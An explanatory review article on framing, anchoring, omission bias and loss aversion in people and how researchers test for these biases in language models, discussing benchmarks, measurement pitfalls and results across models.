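# Human decision biases in language models: framing, omission bias and their change with scale

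## The biases and how they are tested in people

A decision bias is a systematic shift in people's choices caused by a feature of the question that should make no difference, such as whether it counts lives saved or lives lost. Psychologists have documented such shifts since the 1970s, mostly with short written problems. Since 2022, researchers have given the same problems to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and their conclusions conflict. Some describe the models as hyper-rational because the stronger ones avoid errors that most people make on problems with a correct answer. Others report that models tuned for conversation favour inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people do. Still others have found biases opposite to the human ones.

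All of these claims use people as the yardstick, so it matters what the original experiments measured and how firm their numbers are.

### Framing and invariance

In the best-known framing problem, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the sure option. A second group of 155 read the same story with the same programmes described by deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the sure option.

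Saving 200 people out of 600 is the same outcome as losing 400, and the two gambles are also equivalent. The drop of 50 percentage points is a framing effect, a change in choice caused by describing the same options differently. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

A framing effect violates invariance, the rule that logically equivalent descriptions of a choice should get the same answer. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman ranked the assumptions of the standard theory of rational choice by how hard they are to give up. Theorists had already dropped or weakened some of them to fit what people do, but invariance was one of the two that seemed essential.

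Neither answer to the disease problem is wrong on its own, since a cautious person can take the sure option under both wordings and a bold person can gamble under both. The error is switching answers when only the wording changes, so a researcher needs answers to both versions before calling anything a bias. In arithmetic puzzles and logic problems, by contrast, a single answer is enough to show an error.

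Switching can also leave people with less money. In another problem from the 1981 paper, 150 people made two choices together. One was between a sure gain of 240 dollars and a 25% chance of gaining 1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of 750 dollars and a 75% chance of losing 1,000. Most (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning 240 dollars and a 75% chance of losing 760. The risky gain and the sure loss, which only 3% picked, give a 25% chance of winning 250 dollars and a 75% chance of losing 750, which is better either way. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined options to another 86 people, all of them chose the better pair.

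The effect also appears in medical decisions. McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982) studied the choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery looked more attractive when the figures gave the chance of living (90 of 100 patients survive the operation) than when they gave the chance of dying (10 of 100 die). Experienced physicians were no less susceptible than patients.

The typical framing effect is smaller than the one in the disease problem. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on positive and negative wording in moral judgments. When separate groups saw the two wordings, the average difference was 0.50 standard deviations. Journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, and correcting for this reduced the difference to 0.22. By a standard conversion, the 72-to-22 split in the disease problem is about 1.2 standard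 deviations. A model may therefore shift less than people did on that problem in 1981 but more than people do on an ordinary item.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to shift toward a number mentioned earlier. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, and it landed on 10 for some and 65 for others. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The paper's explanation is that people start from the number they are given and adjust too little.

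The wheel matters to the design because everyone could see that it was random. If the number had come from somebody who might know the answer, moving towards it would have been reasonable. Similarly, when a number in a model's prompt reads like an informed guess, a shift towards it is weak evidence of bias.

### Loss aversion and the value function

Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. It belongs to prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people choose between risky options, in which people value changes from a reference point and not their total wealth. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, wrote the value of gaining or losing an amount $x$ as

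$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\beta} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the curve bends. When they are below 1, going from 10 to 20 dollars matters more than going from 110 to 120. The parameter $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how much losses weigh relative to gains. They weigh the same when $\lambda$ is 1, losses weigh more when it is above 1 (loss aversion), and gains weigh more when it is below 1.

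Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers by having 25 graduate students compare gambles with sure sums over three one-hour sessions. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median lambda was 2.25. Coin tosses gave similar results. To accept an even chance of losing 100 dollars, the median student wanted an even chance of winning 202. The required win was 61 dollars for a loss of 25, and 280 for a loss of 150. Twenty-five students is a small sample for a figure that has become the usual human benchmark.

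In this formula, the reversal in the disease problem comes from the bend in the value curve, not from loss aversion. We can see this by applying the 1992 exponents to lives instead of dollars and weighting each outcome by its stated probability. In the gain wording, the sure option is worth $200^{0.88}$, about 106, and the gamble is worth a third of $600^{0.88}$, about 93, so the sure option is better. In the loss wording, the sure option is worth $-\lambda \times 195$ and the gamble $-\lambda \times 186$, so the gamble is better whatever the value of lambda. Tversky and Kahneman add that people underweight moderate and high probabilities, which also contributes to the reversal. Lambda matters when a single choice mixes gains with losses, as the coin toss does. A model could therefore show a strong framing effect with a lambda of 1, or a weak framing effect with a high lambda.

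### Omission bias and action bias

Omission bias is a preference for inaction that persists even when the outcomes of acting and not acting are swapped. In an early study, *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) described a flu that kills 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents the flu but sometimes kills. They asked students for the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Someone who only counts deaths should accept 9 in 10,000. The mean answer was about 5.5, and it was much the same when students were asked about supporting a vaccination law.

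A separate experiment with 53 students suggests why. When asked how much risk the government should tolerate in a compulsory programme, 23% said none and 9% accepted 9 or more in 10,000. Ritov and Baron then changed one detail, so that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the flu anyway, and 47% accepted the maximum. People seem to have been bothered by causing the death of a child who would otherwise have lived. In a pilot study, several students wrote about responsibility, and one explained that a death from the vaccine would have been their own fault.

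The size of the bias depends heavily on how the question is asked. A mean answer of 5.5 implies that people treat a death from the vaccine as roughly twice as bad as a death from the flu. Ritov and Baron also fixed vaccine deaths at 10 in 100,000 and asked 40 students how many flu deaths would justify the vaccine. The mean answer was 2,584. When vaccine deaths were set at 1,000, it was 10,693. The implied weight therefore ranges from about 2 to more than 250 within one paper, although a few answers close to outright refusal can raise a mean that much.

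Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, tested omission bias with stories that did not involve vaccines. In one story a tennis player, John, knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. In some endings he recommends the dressing, and in another he keeps quiet while the opponent orders it. John wants the same result each time. Of 57 students, 65% rated the silence as less immoral than the recommendation, and only one rated it as worse. In a second story, about a witness who lies or stays silent after a car accident, 68% rated the silence as less immoral than the lie.

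These are judgments of somebody else's conduct. Another experiment in the same paper asked people to evaluate options as the decision maker, and it comes closest to the swapped design in the definition. An infection has a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and a treatment removes that risk but has a 15% chance of causing the same damage. Forty-eight people rated both options as a physician, as the patient and as a public health official. In 13% of the comparisons, they rated doing nothing above treating, although doing nothing was riskier. With the percentages swapped, they rated the riskier treatment above doing nothing in only 2%. People therefore favored the riskier option more often when it was inaction, but in the great majority of cases they preferred the lower risk. Ritov and Baron note that most participants in both sets of studies showed no bias. A model that picks inaction in both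 versions of most dilemmas is doing what only a minority of these people did.

Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, disputed whether the effect involves omission and whether it is a bias. Critics argued that vaccination is too complicated a dilemma to reveal a general preference for inaction, and that asking people to balance death rates does not measure the same thing as simply asking them to choose. They also doubted that the effect would persist if each person saw only one version of a story.

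Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, tested that last doubt. They reran the tennis and witness stories with 313 people, each of whom read only one ending per story. Participants still judged harm through action more harshly, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations for immorality and 0.40 to 0.53 for responsibility. The meta-analysis *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) combined 21 samples and found an overall effect of 0.45, with a wide confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for morality and blame than for decisions. This matters here because a model asked what to do faces a decision, and the human evidence for omission bias in decisions is weaker than the popularity of the term suggests.

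Omission bias does not appear everywhere. Baron and Ritov, in *Reference points and omission bias*, found that people always judged an act worse than an omission when both led to the worse outcome, but that the difference shrank or reversed when both led to the better one. Jiménez, Tehrani and Mesoudi, in *No Evidence that Omission and Confirmation Biases Affect the Perception and Recall*, found no omission bias in what people take in and remember about vaccines. However, Tahamata and Tseng (2025) reported the bias in moral vignettes that other researchers had designed for a different purpose.

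People also show the opposite pattern, action bias, which is a preference for acting even when the outcomes are swapped. Ritov and Baron cite their own earlier work, in which participants leaned towards action when the decision maker held a position of responsibility. The role alone may not be enough to produce this preference, because Spranca and colleagues found no significant difference between their physician, patient and official. Still, the human baseline can switch between omission bias and action bias depending on the scenario, so a claim that a model departs from it needs a comparison with people who answered the same scenario.

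### Agreement with the question

Survey researchers use the term acquiescence for the tendency to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and they guard against it by wording some items in reverse. Yes-no bias is the broader tendency to give the same answer, whether "yes" or "no", to a question and its reverse. It can be mistaken for a moral preference. For example, a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to stay silent, and someone who saw only the first answer could conclude that the model prefers inaction.

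### Base, chat and reasoning models

The models under test differ in their training. Developers train a base model only to predict text, using an enormous body of writing. It continues whatever text it receives, so a researcher typically gives it the disease problem and compares the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" as the next word. Further training on instructions and on human preferences between answers turns the base model into a chat model, which acts as an assistant. A reasoning model is also trained to write out intermediate thinking before it answers, often with rewards for final answers that a program can check. Each stage could add or remove a bias. A base model could pick up framing effects from human writing, and the people who rate answers could reward caution. Written reasoning could help by restating both versions of a problem in one standard form, such as always counting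 survivors. In their 1986 paper, Tversky and Kahneman described this as one way to secure invariance and observed that people do not do it unprompted.

### What a test on a model can show

A test on a model has four possible results. The manipulation can shift the model's choices in the same direction as people's and by about as much, shift them further in that direction (an amplified bias), have no effect (an absent bias), or shift them in the opposite direction (a reversed bias). The table illustrates these results with the disease problem. Its first row gives the 1981 data, and the other rows are invented examples.

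| Result | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in 1981 | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
| Human direction, human strength | 80% | 32% | 48 points |
| Amplified | 98% | 5% | 93 points |
| Absent | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Reversed | 30% | 65% | −35 points |

The rows for models are not quite comparable with the row for people. Each student answered once, so 72% is a share of individuals who differ from one another. A model's percentage usually describes one system over repeated runs, or the probability it assigns to an option. If a model gives its favoured answer nearly every time, a slight change in preference can move the figure from almost 100% to almost 0%. The bias will then look amplified, partly because a single system varies less than a group of people.

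A lack of measured bias can also be misleading. A model that always picks the first option will answer the same way under both wordings without showing any understanding of the problem. Researchers can cancel out such effects by presenting the options in both orders, under different labels and with the question reversed. The course of action the model still favours is its stance.

Averages can also hide opposing responses in the human data. In one experiment, Ritov and Baron asked 30 students whether knowing that some children were especially vulnerable to the flu, but not which ones, would change their willingness to vaccinate. Twelve said they would be less likely to vaccinate and 13 said more likely, a net difference of one person even though 25 of the 30 said their willingness would change. Spranca and colleagues found a similar split using a scenario in which a mechanic can switch a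 runaway train between tracks. When two men ended up at risk instead of three, 10 people ranked switching the train to that track above leaving it there, and 9 ranked it below.

The same can happen across a set of problems given to one model. If a change of wording raises the share of sure choices by 40 points in five problems and lowers it by 40 points in five others, the average shift is zero, even though the model's advice on every problem depends on the wording. Averaging the sizes of the shifts without their signs gives 40 points, which is closer to the effect on a user who asks about any one of the problems.

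The unsigned average also has a flaw, because it counts random variation in either direction as movement. Even the 1992 students' answers were noisy. When they valued the same gambles again in a later session, the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.55. A shift between wordings therefore means little until the researcher has also given the model the identical wording several times and measured how much its answers vary.

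## Questionnaire tests: classic vignettes and large benchmarks

The simplest way to look for a bias in a model is to give it the questionnaire that psychologists give to people. The researcher enters a short written scenario, or vignette, and records the answer. To test for framing or anchoring, the researcher also enters a second version that differs only in the frame or the anchor, using a new conversation for each version so that the first answer cannot affect the second.

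### Classic problems on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022; published in PNAS in 2023) tested the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on 12 vignettes, using a setting that makes the model give the same answer every time. GPT-3 got six right, and its six errors were all ones that people commonly make.

One of the errors was on the Linda problem, which describes an outspoken, politically active woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. GPT-3 chose the second option, as most people do, but it cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. GPT-3 also gave the tempting wrong answer to all three puzzles in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people override a quick first response.

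GPT-3 did better than most people on Wason's card task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to pick the cards that could disprove the rule that a vowel on one side means an even number on the other. Most people pick A and 4, but GPT-3 correctly picked A and 7.

Binz and Schulz then altered some of the vignettes. When they listed the cards as 4, 7, A and K, GPT-3 picked A and K. In both orders it chose A and the last card, so its earlier correct answer may have had little to do with logic. In another problem, 15% of a city's taxis are blue and 85% are green, and GPT-3 had given roughly the right probability for the colour of a taxi in an accident. When asked for the probability that the taxi was black, it said 20%. In one of the reflection puzzles, a bat costs a dollar more than a ball. When the researchers changed this to a dollar more "than the bat", which makes no sense, GPT-3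 still priced the ball at 10 cents, the usual wrong answer to the original.

These results come from single prompts, but they suggest that the model was partly completing familiar texts. Binz and Schulz therefore gave GPT-3 models thousands of computer-generated choices between gambles. Only the largest model did better than chance, and none did as well as people. They also repeated Kahneman and Tversky's early analysis of gambles and found three of six human biases. GPT-3's preferences changed when a choice involved losses instead of gains, it favoured certain outcomes even when their expected value was slightly lower, and it gave a difference between two small probabilities more weight than the same difference between two larger ones. According to the survey *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), Hagendorff and colleagues later reported that ChatGPT and GPT-4 avoided the intuitive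 errors of earlier models.

Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, tested GPT-3.5, the chat model then behind ChatGPT, and gave nearly identical prompts to people. To test anchoring, they asked for a random number, either between 10 and 20 or between 100 and 200, then asked whether John, a bartender in Memphis, owned more or fewer books than that number, and finally asked for an estimate of exactly how many he owned. In the framing test, a doctor rated a medicine from 1 to 7 after learning either that 70 of 100 patients had improved or that 30 had not.

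Three more tests covered other biases. One was a new version of the Linda problem, about a woman reading in a café. Another was a choice between two phones, where the cheaper one had better expert ratings but the boss's brother had owned one that broke. In the last, a collector with two identical coins had to give one away.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate of books, low / high number | 20.8 / 106.0 | 22.5 / 80.5 |
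| Mean rating of the medicine, positive / negative wording | 5.0 / 4.0 | 5.2 / 4.6 |
| Chose "artist who likes to read" over "artist" | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Rejected the cheaper, better-rated phone | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Kept the coin owned for longer | 37 of 40 | 34 of 40 |

In all five results, the model shifts in the same direction as people, and at least slightly further. For anchoring, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) measure the size of the effect with an index that divides the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors. The index is 0 if the anchors have no effect and 1 if the estimates move as far as the anchors do. With anchors of roughly 15 and 150, it is about 0.63 for GPT-3.5 and 0.43 for the human participants. For the wheel of fortune in the 1974 experiment, it is 0.36.

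Unlike the wheel's number, the range came from the questioner, and people could reasonably take it as a hint about how many books someone owns. In the framing test, GPT-3.5 gave a rating of 5 in all 11 runs with the positive wording and 4 in all 11 with the negative one. A model that repeats one whole number for each wording can only shift by whole points, so the one-point shift is poor evidence that framing affects GPT-3.5 more than it affects people, whose ratings shifted by 0.6.

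### Benchmarks built from templates

A few hand-written prompts are weak evidence of how a model behaves in general, so later researchers wrote templates and had a program fill them in. In *Cognitive Bias in High-Stakes Decision-Making with LLMs*, Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a template about college admissions. Each prompt puts the model in the role of an admissions officer and describes an invented student by country, degree, university and grades. The published version, *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, contains 13,465 prompts. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2, Meta's family of open models.

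The framing pair has two versions, "Would you admit this student?" and "Would you reject this student?", and the researchers compare the admission rates. The student is the same in both, so the rates should match. But a bias toward answering "yes" or "no" could also produce a gap, since a model that tends to answer "no" would reject students under the first question and admit them under the second.

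Their anchoring test also differs from the wheel of fortune. The model judges a series of students in one conversation, with its earlier decisions still in view, and then judges the same students in other orders. Each student's score is the difference between how often the model admits that student across orders and how often it admits students overall. Echterhoff and colleagues define the score as a normalised distance between two pairs of probabilities, which simplifies to this difference. If the model admits 30% of students overall and a particular student in 90% of orders, that student's score is 0.6, which they read as a confident decision. They take a score near 0 to mean that the model was unsure and that the order could sway it. But a model that admits everybody also scores 0, even though its decisions never depend on the order.

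Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. They ranked 188 biases by how often they appear in management research and kept 30 of the most common, dropping a few that were duplicates or had no clear test for a model. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 200 scenarios, one for each pairing of eight manager positions with 25 industries. With five tests per bias in each scenario, the full set has 30,000 tests. They ran the tests on 20 models from eight developers, and the whole project cost under 800 dollars in computing fees. Kraishan has since reused the test set.

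Every test has a control template and a treatment template, both with gaps. In the anchoring test, both begin with a manager at some organisation who has to allocate a resource. GPT-4o, which is told not to include any numbers, fills in the details, and the program copies them into both versions. In one example, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company must allocate a budget for promoting a new service package on social media. The control version asks which allocation level the manager chooses and offers 11 options from 0% to 100%. The treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%, a number the program drew, and then asks the same question with the same options.

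The model under test can reason freely before it picks an option, and a second prompt extracts the choice. In a random half of the tests the options appear in reverse order. The score is

$$m = \frac{k\,\bigl(|a_1-y_1|-|a_2-y_2|\bigr)}{\max\bigl(|a_1-y_1|,\;|a_2-y_2|\bigr)}$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the control and treatment answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are reference points, and $k$ is 1 or −1 to give the score the right sign. It runs from −1 to 1.

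Suppose a model chooses 40% in the control version and 60% in the treatment version. If we use the anchor as the reference point for both answers and set $k$ to 1, the control answer is 47 points from the anchor and the treatment answer is 27 points from it. The score is (47 − 27) / 47, or about 0.43. A model that chose 40% both times would score 0. A model that dropped to 20% in the treatment version would score (47 − 67) / 67, or about −0.30, which means the effect is reversed.

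The division makes the scores hard to compare. A model that moved from 70% to 80% would score (17 − 7) / 17, or 0.59, although it shifted only half as much as the model that scored 0.43. A manager therefore cannot work out from an average score of 0.4 how many percentage points an anchor adds to a budget.

With that caveat, anchoring was among the stronger effects, with an average of 0.39. Scores ranged from −0.05 for WizardLM-2 7B, a small model from Microsoft, to 0.67 for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4o scored 0.60 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.35. The framing test described a measure to a manager either positively, as a percentage, or negatively, as the remaining percentage, and asked for an evaluation. The average framing score was 0.41, with 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.38 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most of the other biases were also in the same direction as in humans. Status quo bias, a preference for whatever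 is already in place, was an exception, as the models tended to favour change. They also reversed the disposition effect, the habit of selling investments that have gained value and holding on to those that have lost it.

Malberg and colleagues' baseline was a program that picks options at random. Its signed scores averaged about zero, but its unsigned average was 0.54, higher than that of any language model they tested (0.32 to 0.41), so rankings by "absolute biasedness" partly measure inconsistency. The smallest Llama model looked fairly unbiased, but it failed to pick any option in a third of the tests. Because the baseline was a program rather than a group of people, the benchmark can show the direction of a model's bias but not whether it is stronger than a human manager's.

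*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) used an even larger benchmark and found behaviour consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases across 45 models.

### Anchoring experiments since 2025

In the telecommunications example, a model could take the 87% as someone's informed guess. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) addresses this by presenting the same number once as the output of a random generator and once as a figure from a reliable source. It counts the number's influence as bias only when the number is presented as random. The paper also calculates the anchoring index on a logarithmic scale, so doubling an estimate counts the same whether the estimate is 10 or 10,000.

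Anchoring is harder to interpret in negotiation, where a buyer may have good reason to respond to an opening price because it carries some information about what the seller will accept. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models play buyers and sellers and told the sellers to use anchoring. The starting price influenced the outcome, as it does with people, but reasoning models were less susceptible. The study found no significant link between susceptibility to anchoring and the personality traits assigned to the models.

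Other results on stronger models conflict. Huang and colleagues compared 11 models and found less anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models. Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models, even when they told the models to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor. Differences in confidence may help to explain the conflict. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes a finding by Owusu and Feldman (2026) that models confident in an answer could resist an anchor even when the answer was wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. If so, a stronger model could seem unaffected by anchors on questions about facts it has seen many times and still follow the anchor when it has to guess a price or a budget.

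Most of these tests compare final answers, which can hide a small effect. An anchor may raise the probability of a higher answer from 10% to 40% without changing the most likely answer. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) therefore measured how anchors shifted the probabilities that six open models assigned to the possible answers. The shifts were mostly towards the anchor but varied a lot between models. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* looks for the internal components that carry the effect. It follows work by Huang and colleagues that traced some of the effect to relatively early layers of the network.

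### The same questions in three languages

Almost all of this research is in English. Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, tested three models in English, Hebrew and Russian, along with 169 people who answered in their chosen language. In August 2025, they questioned each model as many times in each language as there were people who answered in it. The study shows how much a questionnaire result can depend on language, though it does not cover anchoring or framing.

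Two tasks concern availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. One question is whether "yes" or "no" is more common, and the other is whether the letter R (or its Hebrew or Russian counterpart) appears more often as the first or the third letter of a word. The third task is a rewritten version of Wason's cards, in which an airline agent has to check that everyone flying abroad shows a passport. The table gives the number of correct answers, out of 58 in English and Hebrew and 53 in Russian.

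| Task | Language | People | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | English | 16 | 2 | 11 | 20 |
| Yes or no | Hebrew | 39 | 49 | 58 | 57 |
| Yes or no | Russian | 10 | 49 | 53 | 16 |
| Letter R | English | 14 | 34 | 42 | 55 |
| Letter R | Hebrew | 14 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Letter R | Russian | 19 | 50 | 23 | 37 |
| Airline check | English | 11 | 49 | 54 | 58 |
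| Airline check | Hebrew | 17 | 51 | 55 | 58 |
| Airline check | Russian | 26 | 24 | 53 | 53 |

Scores vary most between languages in the yes-or-no task, where Claude was right every time in Hebrew and Russian but only 11 times out of 58 in English. The question itself probably explains some of this. The researchers based the correct answers on word counts from large collections of text. In English, "no" is about 13 times as common as "yes", partly because it also appears in phrases such as "no money". The Hebrew word for "no" also means "not". In Russian the two words are close in frequency, with "yes" ahead. Someone who thinks only of answers to questions could reasonably say "yes" in all three languages and be right only in Russian. People's scores also varied widely between languages, from 10 out of 53 in Russian to 39 out of 58 in Hebrew.

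GPT-4o's score on the airline task dropped from 49 of 58 in English to 24 of 53 in Russian, although the logic is the same in both languages. There was only one translation per language, so the cause could be that particular text. Grander and colleagues also mention an earlier comparison in which GPT-3.5's performance on tests of availability, framing and representativeness (judging likelihood by resemblance to a stereotype) differed significantly between English, Spanish and Italian.

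### Test items in the training data

Textbooks and websites have reprinted the Linda problem and the disease problem for decades, usually with an explanation of the mistake. A model trained on those pages might give the right answer because it has seen the explanation, or the typical human answer because it has seen reports of what people choose. Either way, the result doesn't measure how the model would treat a new problem. The two effects bias the result in opposite directions, so there is no simple correction.

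In early trials by Suri and colleagues, ChatGPT consistently made the usual error on the Linda problem. The day after Suri described this in a widely read social media post, ChatGPT answered correctly. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's training on human feedback may have been responsible, but they could not check this, and an unrelated update could have had the same effect. They therefore wrote new problems and avoided both Linda and the disease problem. They also needed new problems because ChatGPT tended not to answer questions about money, and many of the original experiments involve prices. The new problems still produced biases in the model, and the results from human participants showed that the problems worked as intended.

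Rewriting the problems has had different effects in other studies. In Binz and Schulz's tests, it turned correct answers into wrong ones, so GPT-3's success on the original cards exaggerated its ability. In a study listed by the review *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2024), Chen and colleagues adapted decision problems to operations management. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred certainty in problems that depend on taste and used shortcuts in problems with a correct answer. In the airline version of Wason's task, the 2025 models mostly kept the correct answer, at least in English and Hebrew. This result is better evidence of reasoning than a correct answer on the original cards, although rules about who must show which document are also a common textbook variant.

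As another precaution, Grander and colleagues told the models not to use any knowledge of well-known puzzles and to treat each task as new. This is a weak safeguard because an instruction cannot remove what a model learned in training. It also adds a difference between the models and the human participants, who did not receive the instruction.

New wording is now common but not universal. Echterhoff and colleagues invented the admissions setting to avoid material that models might have seen, and *Anchors in the Machine* used alternative questions and anchors for the same reason. By contrast, *Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested 12 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on 20 anchoring items adapted from Jacowitz and Kahneman's 1995 paper. In one, the model estimates the highest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica after the prompt mentions 15 or 85 degrees Fahrenheit. The model may know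 the record whether or not it has seen the experiment, and the Owusu and Feldman result suggests that a confident memory would hide its susceptibility to anchors.

### Answer scales and single wordings

New items can still give the model too little information to answer well. The telecommunications manager has to choose a share of the budget without knowing its size, what else it must cover or what the promotion should achieve. No answer is better supported than another, and the only figure in the treatment prompt is the anchor, so people would probably use it too. A prompt with evidence about the right budget would better show how the model behaves when somebody relies on it.

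Getting a model to choose can also require extra prompting. Suri and colleagues began their prompts by asking ChatGPT to pretend to be an agent that can do anything, because it otherwise tended to reply that it lacked the information to answer. That was arguably the best response to a question about a stranger's books. Their results therefore describe the model's answers under a prompt designed to prevent that response.

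They also had to choose the details of the story. When John lived in Boston, ChatGPT mentioned the city's universities as a reason for him to own more books, so they moved him to Memphis. The choice is defensible, but it means all 60 runs use one version of the story. The repeated runs show that the model's answer to this prompt is stable, but even a very low p-value cannot show what would happen if John were a nurse in Chicago.

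Malberg and colleagues vary the story much more, with 200 scenarios for each bias. But all 1,000 of their anchoring tests use the same question, "Do you intend to allocate more than...?", so a model that reacts oddly to that phrase will do so in all of them. Using several templates for each bias and collecting repeated answers to each prompt would both make the average more trustworthy. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested seven older models, in a study covered by The Decoder's *Inconsistent and illogical*, and found that the same model often gave completely different answers to the same problem. They also found that most of the wrong answers were not the ones people typically give.

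## Loss aversion and risk preferences estimated from models' choices

A vignette can show that a language model is biased in the same direction as people, but it gives only a rough idea of how strongly. Economists measure the strength by offering someone many gambles and fitting a utility function, a formula that gives each option a number, to the choices. In Tversky and Kahneman's value function, the parameter lambda measures loss aversion, and researchers can estimate it for a language model too.

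If we assume for simplicity that the value of money is proportional to its amount, a coin toss that wins 110 dollars or loses 100 is worth 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 100 = 5 to an agent with a lambda of 1, so the agent accepts. For an agent with a lambda of 2.25, the toss is worth 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = −57.5, so the agent refuses. The break-even lambda is 1.1, so one answer only shows whether an agent's lambda is above or below that.

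Testing a model on more gambles narrows the range of possible values for lambda. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), the gain stays at 6 dollars while the loss varies. If a model accepts a loss of 4 dollars but refuses a loss of 5, its lambda is between 6/5 and 6/4, and the estimate is the average of the two, 1.35.

Neither agent in the example is making a logical error, because lambda measures a preference. But an agent that refuses a long series of such bets gives up an average of 5 dollars per bet.

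### Estimates for models from 2023 and 2024

Fitting a utility function only makes sense if the choices are consistent with one. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the risk task, the model made 25 decisions at different prices, each time dividing 100 points between two assets, only one of which would pay out. If it picks bundle X when it could have afforded bundle Y, and later picks Y when X is cheaper, no ordinary utility function can explain both choices. The researchers scored consistency from 0 to 1, where 0.9 means the contradictions disappear only if we assume the model wastes up to 10% of its budget.

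GPT-3.5 averaged 0.998 over 100 runs, and people averaged 0.980. When the better outcome had a probability of 0.5, the fitted function gave it a weight of 0.508 for GPT-3.5 and 0.618 for people. The experiment included no losses, so it provides no estimate of lambda.

A model could get a perfect consistency score of 1 without careful calculation by always spending 50 points on each asset, since a standard utility function produces that behaviour. GPT-3.5's consistency also depended on the wording. The original prompts described prices as the number of units that one point buys. When Chen and colleagues instead gave the number of points that one unit costs, with the same budgets, the average score fell to 0.901. When they replaced free allocation with a list of 11 options, it fell to 0.843. People's scores fell too, but by less. The researchers did not estimate preferences for GPT-3.5 in either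 altered version, because its choices no longer looked like utility maximisation.

*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) included losses and compared nine models with the students in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment. Each prompt described a gamble and seven sure amounts, and the model accepted or rejected each amount. The point where its answers switched gave the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the model treated as equal in value to the gamble. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed a basic consistency test. The other seven models failed it, for example by accepting a sure amount after rejecting a better one. Both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo showed weaker loss aversion than the students. When every outcome was a loss, GPT-4 Turbo tended to gamble to avoid a sure loss, as people do, while GPT-4 tended to take the sure loss.

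Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, reported much larger differences. They used lists of paired gambles from an experiment that Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen had run in Vietnam, and gave each model the lists 300 times. The average loss-aversion coefficient (lambda) was 1.48 for GPT-4 Turbo, 2.33 for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 6.32 for Claude 3 Opus, compared with 3.47 for their human sample.

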